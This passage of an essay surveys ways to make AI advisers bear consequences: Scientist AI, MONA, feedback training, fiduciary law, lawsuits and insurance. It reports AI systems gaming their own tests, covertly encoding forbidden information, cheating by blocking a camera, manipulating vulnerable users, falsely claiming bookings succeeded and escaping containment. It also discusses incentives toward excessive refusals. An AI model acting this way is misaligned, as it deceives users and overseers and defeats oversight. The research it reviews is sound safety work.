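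The main theorem is that whenever no forecaster can do better by changing his own forecasts, the client chooses the option she would have chosen if she had known the truth, and all the forecasts for that option are honest. A forecaster gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable result, because it helps his rival just as much. Hudson also proves that only this kind of competition works if the rule must treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike.

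The forecasters don't need to share the client's preferences or even know them, which is an advantage over paying an adviser with shares in her result. Competition should also encourage effort, since a forecaster who has read the lease will usually beat one who hasn't. But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model might make the same mistake about bakeries, in which case neither would gain or lose from it.

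Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy became better at forecasting the result of whichever action the client chose, but worse at forecasting the results of the others. The client's benefit soon stopped rising with these models, but it kept rising when the models competed.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose designing a whole AI system to be indifferent to outcomes. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and assist research on more capable AI. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world.

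Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, has since described real incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*).

The 2026 version of Scientist AI separates a Predictor, which only estimates probabilities, from a program called the scaffold, which decides how to use them. The Predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims. If a magazine article says that every town needs a bakery, the data record this as the magazine's claim, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true. This is meant to let the Predictor learn about people's hopes and fears without imitating them.

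Developers may penalise the Predictor when its forecasts don't fit the evidence, but they may never reward or select it for what happened after people used its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, and describe the Predictor as "given no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about". In the example of the moving number, a Predictor that fully met their formal condition could not steer the number towards 10, because it would have to pull it equally hard towards −10. They concede that the Predictor could still pull the number towards zero.

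If several forecasts would each come true, the scaffold has to choose one by explicit rules that people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses that choice. The scaffold also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The main safety result is a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

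probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours harm, but they do not measure either one.

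The result also does not cover honest mistakes, which matter most for everyday advice. A Predictor with no goals could still misread a balance sheet and cost the family its savings. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls.

### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to reinforcement learning, which developers already use. When a model takes several steps, ordinary training rewards the first step for everything that follows. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with a supervisor's judgement:

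ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the first step, and a₁ is the supervisor's estimate of how useful that step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor. It gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, which the researchers scored with the model's own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then to write bad programs that passed them. When trained with MONA instead, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a set of good tests that it had not seen.

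In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

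In the third experiment, a simulated agent could block a camera and then collect its reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

A model trained with MONA cannot learn a good plan that its supervisor fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the AI system AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A supervisor who shared their first reaction would have trained the model not to play it. An imperfect supervisor may also teach the model very little. When Heath replaced the perfect supervisor with a trained model, the best run had no cheating but only 11.9% intended behaviour,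 though the runs were very short and longer training might have improved this. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can usually still detect and correct their cheating.

They do, however, criticise hindsight feedback. When they based the supervisor's approval on a simulation of the loan decision, the model again covertly encoded nationality in its summaries. They rank approval as safest when supervisors base it on a prediction of how they would finish the task themselves. Using simulated results is riskier, and waiting for real results amounts to ordinary training.

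But MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because flattery wins approval in a single step. Hindsight simulation was designed for that problem and is probably more useful for one answer about a bakery. MONA matters more for a model that manages the woman's money for months and can prepare in March for a favourable review in June.

### What models learn from users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users to test what happens when a model can earn approval by manipulating people. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward this, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests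 for sycophancy and toxicity were then no different from the original model's.

Safeguards helped only partly. The researchers mixed safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it, but this had little effect on the therapy conversations. In another setting, the model's booking tool always failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

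All of these users were simulated, and the models are now old. A later paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), examines the misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The distinction is useful because a model can influence people without such tactics, and the tactics can fail.

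Rewarding real results would reduce some of this manipulation, because a traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will not give the booking assistant a good rating. But in another of Williams and colleagues' settings, ratings already reflected the user's later experience, and this made the advice worse. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but many harmful choices feel good at first.

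Waiting longer would help with cigarettes, but a model could still be rewarded for steering the woman. Suppose her satisfaction is her result minus the result she had hoped for. If her result is 6, her satisfaction is -2 if she had hoped for 8 and 2 if she had hoped for 4. A model rewarded for her satisfaction could therefore gain four points by lowering her hopes, without improving her life. If the reward depended on her wealth instead, the model could gain by pushing her to work longer hours, whether or not she wanted to.

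There is little evidence yet of long-term steering. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

### Weighing results and pursuing them

An adviser can care about the woman's losses in two ways. He can weigh them properly when deciding what to recommend, or he can try to make sure she avoids them by choosing his words for their effect on her. The safety argument is mainly against the second, so a developer might try to build an adviser that does only the first.

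In principle, advice can take a client's losses into account even if the adviser doesn't care about them. Suppose a project will either gain her 6,000 or lose her 10,000, and a Predictor without goals puts the chance of success at 0.6. A simple calculation shows that she should expect to lose 400. This calculation counts her losses in full, but the Predictor has no reason to bias its estimate. The program around the Predictor can use the same calculation to decide when a question is worth asking, so an indifferent adviser can still ask useful questions.

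Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction. They allow developers to train a Predictor to forecast consequences, but not to select it based on what its forecasts bring about. Results can still enter the data for a later training run as ordinary evidence. The next Predictor then learns about bakeries from a record that one failed, without learning which answers lead to good reports.

The separation can fail in the scaffold. Suppose the program drafts 100 replies to the woman, has the Predictor estimate how well off she would be after reading each one, and sends the best. Every estimate may be honest, but the program would still be choosing the reply that persuades her most effectively, which could be a frightening exaggeration. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around their Predictor can still be an agent. The program is safer if it compares her options and reports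 the results plainly than if it compares possible replies.

Developers can also break the strict rule when they choose which model to release. Running a trial and rejecting any version that leaves users worse off is a sensible precaution, but it selects a model for its consequences, which the rule forbids. The breach seems minor because choosing between two versions provides only one yes-or-no signal. Training on results provides one for every answer, which gives the model far more information for learning a strategy to steer people.

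| Training method | What earns reward | Can steering the user earn reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The user's approval | Yes, through flattery |
| Hindsight simulation | A rating after a simulated result | Not through false hope alone, but possibly through her choices or standards |
| Reward for real results | What happens to the user | Yes, through anything that changes the result |
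| Counterfactual oracle | Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | No, if hidden answers stay hidden |
| Competing forecasters | Accuracy compared with a rival's | No, under the theorem's assumptions |
| MONA | A supervisor's judgement of each step | Yes within one step, but not by preparing for later ones |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | Agreement with fixed evidence | No, if training meets the requirements |

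The counterfactual oracle, the competing forecasters and the Predictor most clearly separate weighing outcomes from pursuing them, but they only supply forecasts, so the client or a program has to weigh the outcomes. MONA leaves that to the supervisor. Rewarding a model for real results trains it to weigh outcomes itself, but also to pursue them. How dangerous that is depends on what else the model can do. A chatbot that answers one question about a bakery can affect the result only through what it tells the woman. An assistant that reads her email, pays her bills and talks to her every day for years has many other ways to make its advice appear to have worked.

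## Can the law make someone else bear the consequences?

Better training doesn't help a family that has already lost its savings. The law can make a person or company answer for a model's advice, even if the model itself has no stake in it. Courts and legislators hold human advisers responsible partly by setting duties for how they treat clients, and partly by making them or their insurers pay when advice does harm.

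### A duty to people who cannot check the work

A client usually hires an adviser because she lacks his expertise, so she can't easily tell whether he is doing the job well. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for fiduciary duty that start from this problem. One is that patients entrust doctors with their bodies and clients entrust advisers with their money, which gives the expert power to harm them. The other, an economic one, is that the duty fills gaps in contracts. The woman could write a contract telling an accountant to review the bakery's books, but it would not mention a clause that lets the landlord double the rent, because she doesn't know such clauses exist. The duty supplies the terms the two would have agreed on if bargaining took no effort or expense, and a court can review the accountant's conduct afterwards.

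Trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors are fiduciaries because of their position. Courts can also infer a fiduciary relationship from the facts, for instance when someone presents himself as an expert and encourages another person to rely on his advice. Besides having power over someone's welfare, a fiduciary must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that employers have such power over employees without being their fiduciaries.

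Scholars divide the resulting duties differently, and Lange counts four. Suppose the woman hires an accountant to invest her $60,000. Loyalty forbids him to choose the bakery to earn a commission. Care requires him to read the lease and the accounts, and not knowing what they contain is no excuse. Good faith limits him to the purposes for which she gave him authority, so he may not invest according to his own political convictions, even competently. Candour requires him to tell her important facts, such as that he also works for the friend.

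If the broker breaks these duties, a court can cancel the transaction, or order him to compensate the woman or hand over his profit. He may have to give up the profit even if she lost nothing. In Lange's example, a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. If the broker had to give up his commission of 300, he would no longer gain by misleading the woman.

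A fiduciary duty mainly covers the adviser's effort and honesty, and it does not give him a share in the result. If he investigated properly and his client's bakery failed because the street was closed for a year, he owes her nothing.

A duty of care can also correct sincere mistakes. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves were not disloyal when they recommended the same funds to clients. But US trust law has a "prudent investor rule" that holds trustees to modern portfolio theory, which favours diversification. Under such a rule, an adviser can't defend a badly diversified portfolio by showing that he believed in it.

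### Does the duty improve human advice?

The best evidence comes from sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now in exchange for payments later. In some US states but not others, common law, which judges make through their decisions, imposes a fiduciary duty on the people who sell these contracts. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used this difference and data on individual sales to find that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points and reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%.

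Over 20 years, $100,000 grows to about $219,000 at 4% a year and about $230,000 at 4.25%. The extra quarter of a percentage point is worth about $11,000.

Entry might have fallen simply because the duty is expensive to comply with, in which case some firms would stay out and the rest would go on advising as before. Or the duty might make bad advice more costly to give, so that firms advise differently. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to separate these effects and found evidence of both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter always improved the quality of advice.

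Sales records leave out people who bought nothing because no adviser was available, so the gain in returns does not show whether savers as a whole were better off. Still, the study shows that a duty enforced by courts can improve advice. When Bakshi and colleagues told models to act as fiduciaries, with no penalty for breaking the rule, the instruction did little to improve their advice.

### Who would owe the duty for a model?

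Fiduciary duty "does not currently extend to conversational AI", according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). But a company that already has fiduciary duties still owes them when it uses a chatbot. Benthall and Shekman call a system that upholds its operator's duties "Fiduciary AI".

Lange would go further and place the duty on the developer of any assistant that people rely on over time. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, and users can't inspect any of these. The developer also designs the assistant to sound attentive and concerned for the user's interests. Lange argues that this amounts to an undertaking to act for the user, even if the terms of service deny it. The duties would be shared among all the companies that control the assistant.

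Whether the duty exists depends on what the assistant is for, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long the developer expects them to keep using it. A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months and given it her own instructions and personal details, but a tool for a single session might not. This test fits companion apps well, but it could exclude the woman who asks one question about $60,000, even though she has far more to lose than someone who chats about recipes every day.

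On Lange's account, the duty of loyalty affects what developers may train for. They may freely reward signals that track how much users benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings mislead but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce use of the product. Rewarding use itself, to keep subscribers or sell advertising, is a clear conflict of interest. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from influencing decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for growth from those who design the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

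The duty of care would oblige developers to look for harm. A user who reads one conversation at a time may not notice that her beliefs have drifted over several months, but the developer can see the pattern across many users. Lange considers a developer in breach if it could have detected such a pattern and didn't try, whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm. This would give companies a legal reason, which they now mostly lack, to find out how their advice turned out. It would also require them to watch users more closely. Lange accepts privacy as a reason to collect less, unless the developer chose a private design to remain ignorant.

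Lange thinks a developer breaches good faith if it makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users, even if it announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. His reason is that users never authorised the developer to impose its view of what is good for them. Yet he also says that flattery breaches candour, so a developer must correct it. A company that made its model less agreeable might therefore be doing its duty or exceeding its authority, depending on how far it went and why. Lange suggests settings that leave the choice with the user, but someone who wants flattery could then switch it back on.

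Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into steps for designing or auditing a system. The designer identifies the setting and its legal requirements, determines whom the system serves, and works out what is in those people's best interests. If they want different things, the designer also has to decide how to combine their interests. These steps must be done before anyone can judge whether the system is loyal and careful.

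The second step is especially difficult for a company that serves millions of people, since the woman and her friend might both be users. Benthall and Shekman point to the duty of impartiality, which already applies to trustees with several beneficiaries. A trustee need not treat beneficiaries equally, but must not choose between them out of favouritism or self-interest. A developer under this duty could not use the woman's more expensive subscription as a reason to favour her. The duty would not protect her husband if he has never used the chatbot.

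### Could a model recognise a breach?

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, proposed using the legal standard for fiduciaries as an instruction to AI systems. If an investor tells an AI agent to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, it may take enormous risks. Adding that it must act as her fiduciary might cover much of what she forgot to specify, provided the model interprets the standard correctly.

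To test that, Nay narrowed more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty to just over 500. A language model broke each one into steps, recording the situation, what someone did, and whether the court viewed it favourably. In separate calls, language models then predicted the court's view from the situation and the action. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. OpenAI's best model at the time was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a small model from 2020 only 27%.

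These models are now very old, and the best one generated the labels that Nay used to score it. Recognising a breach in a court opinion is also easier than avoiding one in a conversation, because the opinion already contains the relevant facts, while an adviser has to find out about details such as the lease.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raised a main objection that also applies to AI companies. Under Delaware law, which governs Facebook and many other large US companies, directors already owe a duty to shareholders. If spending less time with a product would benefit users but hurt shareholders, directors can't be loyal to both, and Khan and Pozen expect shareholders to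 win. They also fear that the label would make lawmakers complacent about these companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replies that this objection misunderstands corporate law. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, and a fiduciary duty to users would be part of the law. A director who knowingly caused the company to breach that duty could be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. Financial firms with shareholders have long owed such duties to clients, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or the firms regard loyalty to clients as incompatible with loyalty to shareholders.

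This answers the objection where the duty is clear, since no director could defend a secret commission by pointing to the share price. The answer is less convincing where the duty is vague, because directors deciding whether a slightly more agreeable model is disloyal will be tempted to choose the profitable interpretation. Tuch concedes that supporters need to be more specific about what companies would owe.

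Lange avoids part of the dispute by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods, and by asking for changes inside companies, such as independent reviews of training. He presents these changes as an addition to regulation, not a substitute. But he leaves open the wider question about online platforms, and his rule would require a company to stop training for engagement if it could not separate that goal from its judgement about users. Shareholders would strongly resist this, so Khan and Pozen's doubts about enforcement remain.

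### Liability and refusals

The law can also make a company pay for harm without making it a fiduciary. If the company had to cover the client's 10,000 loss after every failure but received none of her 6,000 gain after a success, it would do best to recommend nothing, like the adviser whose employer fines him only for failures.

Courts seldom impose a rule that harsh. In an ordinary negligence case, an adviser pays only if he was careless. But courts look at advice after it has gone wrong, so they may blame a careful adviser by mistake. If they wrongly blamed the company for one in ten failures of sound advice, recommending a project with a 90% chance of success would cost it 100 on average, or five months of a subscription at 20 a month. Refusing to advise would cost it nothing in court, because nobody sues over a chatbot's failure to recommend a good bakery.

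Research on doctors suggests how strong this effect could be. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists at high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, meaning they ordered tests or avoided patients to reduce their risk of being sued. About 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures, which is the closest medical equivalent of a chatbot's refusal.

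Doctors may exaggerate in such surveys, and studies of their behavior find smaller effects. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that legal reforms limiting doctors' liability reduced hospital spending on elderly US heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US military's health system, where active-duty patients treated in military hospitals can't sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, again without measurable harm.

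The threat of lawsuits seems to produce some care that patients don't need, but such care doesn't dominate medicine. An AI developer has less reason than a doctor to be overcautious in some ways and more in others. It earns nothing from an unnecessary test, and users who get too many refusals can switch to a competitor within minutes. But it can refuse a whole category of questions with almost no effort.

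### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

The suits filed in 2026 ask courts to decide whether a developer is responsible for what users do with its model's advice. Several concern medicine:

- Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.
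- David Rosenthal of Washington alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he ended up in hospital.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

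In another case, the plaintiff never used the chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon Life, an insurer, in January 2024. She later uploaded her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT, which supported her suspicion that he had misled her. She fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

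Nippon is clearly an affected party. If it wins, developers will have a financial reason to consider people outside the conversation, which users' ratings do not give them. But Dela Torre made her own decisions, and a court may well hold her responsible for them. OpenAI makes a related argument in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

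The legal basis of a claim matters as much as who wins, because each one gives developers a different way to avoid paying.

| Legal claim | What the company did wrong, if the claim succeeds | How it could avoid such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Practising without a licence | Gave advice reserved for professionals, good or bad | Refuse to apply its advice to the user's case |
| Negligence | Failed to take reasonable care | Take more care, or refuse |
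| Product liability | Sold a product with a defective design | Redesign the product |
| Breach of consumer protection law | Treated consumers unfairly or misled them | Change the product or the claims about it |

Nippon, Winters and the epilepsy patient's parents all allege unlicensed practice. Of the four legal bases, this seems the worst for improving advice, since a developer could be in breach even if its model advised better than most doctors. Stanford Law School instead treats Nippon's case as a product liability case, arguing that the underlying failure was in ChatGPT's design.

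The woman with the bakery would find it harder to sue than these patients. She would have to show that the advice was careless and caused the loss, and courts in many US states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Courts often make an exception when the adviser was a professional or a fiduciary, so her claim could depend on whether the developer counts as a fiduciary. Contracts can limit claims further. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that paid $3,000 a year could recover at most $3,000 of a $60,000 loss.

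### Regulators and new rules

Public authorities can act where individual users can't afford to. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 under state consumer protection laws, alleging that the company's chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. That month the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a new law about advice.

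No federal law makes AI developers liable for bad advice as such. The draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording seems to fit an agent that deletes a stranger's files better than a chatbot that gives advice. The woman is a user, not a third party, and if she ruins her friend by withdrawing her money, that is her action, not the model's.

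Some states have dealt with professional advice directly. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers to imply that a chatbot is a licensed health professional. New York legislators were advancing a similar bill, covering all licensed professionals, when Nippon sued OpenAI. The bill would let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Rules against posing as a professional prevent one kind of deception, but a chatbot can still give the same bad advice without claiming to be a professional.

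The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a family that lost only its savings.

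The EU's new product liability directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper's health column was not a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the column or faulty software. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses such as emergency patient triage, but its 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

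### Insurance against broken promises

Insurance lets a company exchange an uncertain loss for a regular premium. It could also compensate a family harmed by AI advice when the small developer responsible has gone bankrupt. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the ability to insure the results of AI work to become more valuable as the work becomes cheap. They argue that companies otherwise have reason to release systems nobody has properly checked, since the companies keep the profits while others share the risk.

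In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed a scheme that removes the need to argue about what counts as a bad result. The provider of an AI agent publishes a promise that a program can check, for example that the agent will email only people on a list. The provider also puts money into an account that is controlled by a program on a blockchain, so it can't freely withdraw the money. As the agent works, software records each action and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record later.

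A user who thinks the agent broke the promise puts down a small deposit and files a claim. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, the user gets the deposit back and receives a fixed payment from the provider's account. If it shows none, the provider keeps the deposit. If the record is missing or altered, the user gets paid anyway, so the provider gains nothing by hiding it.

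Hua and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. It found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and similar facts in a standard form. It raised a false alarm in 7.4% of the runs without a violation. Most of the successes came from a benchmark of planted attacks. In simulated customer service, which resembles advice more closely, it found violations in 18% of the runs that contained them before the change and 60% after.

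These rates affect how large the payment must be. Suppose the system proves 60% of violations and only one user in ten notices and files a claim. The provider then pays for 6% of violations, so each payment must be about 17 times the harm for the provider to bear the full average harm. Payments that large would tempt users to trick an agent into breaking its promises. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep to its rules even when a user tries to trick it.

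Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a deposit than to ordinary insurance. The provider pays claims from its own money, nobody pools risks across companies, and Hua and colleagues do not work out how to price the promises. The scheme also covers only rules that a program can check from the record, which excludes a rule like "give suitable advice." A provider could promise that its model would never recommend putting more than a tenth of someone's savings into one business without first recording how much cash they have in reserve. The check would catch a recommendation made without that record, but not one that failed to take the recorded amount into account.

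### How premiums could reach training

An ordinary insurer would cover harm from advice more broadly and base the premium on expected claims. Suppose a model gives one kind of financial advice a million times a year, and one case in 10,000 leads to a valid claim of $50,000. The insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. If it believes that a new version halves the rate of harm, it can reduce the premium by $2.5 million, which gives the developer a reason to spend up to that amount each year on better training.

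Claims would also provide some of the information that hindsight feedback lacks. A family that expects compensation has good reason to report a loss two years later, and the claim file would contain both the original advice and the outcome. An insurer that covered several developers could collect enough of these files to detect rare disasters. Developers could then use the files to test or train new models.

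Premiums also depend on whether claims come steadily or all at once. If the million cases are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. But a fault in one model can affect everyone who uses it. Suppose a bad update causes 10,000 claims in one year out of 100, and there are no claims in the other 99. The average is still 100 a year, but the insurer needs $500 million available for the bad year, so it may charge far more than $5 million a year or decline to cover the risk. Insuring several developers would not help much if their models made the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that an AI used to check another AI may share its blind spots.

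Insurance doesn't remove the incentive to refuse. A developer could lower its premium by making the model answer fewer questions, and an insurer has no reason to object, since refusals cost it nothing. A regulator or a large customer, such as a bank that offers the chatbot to its clients, could correct this by testing each version on both sound and bad projects, and penalising the developer when the model turns down sound ones.
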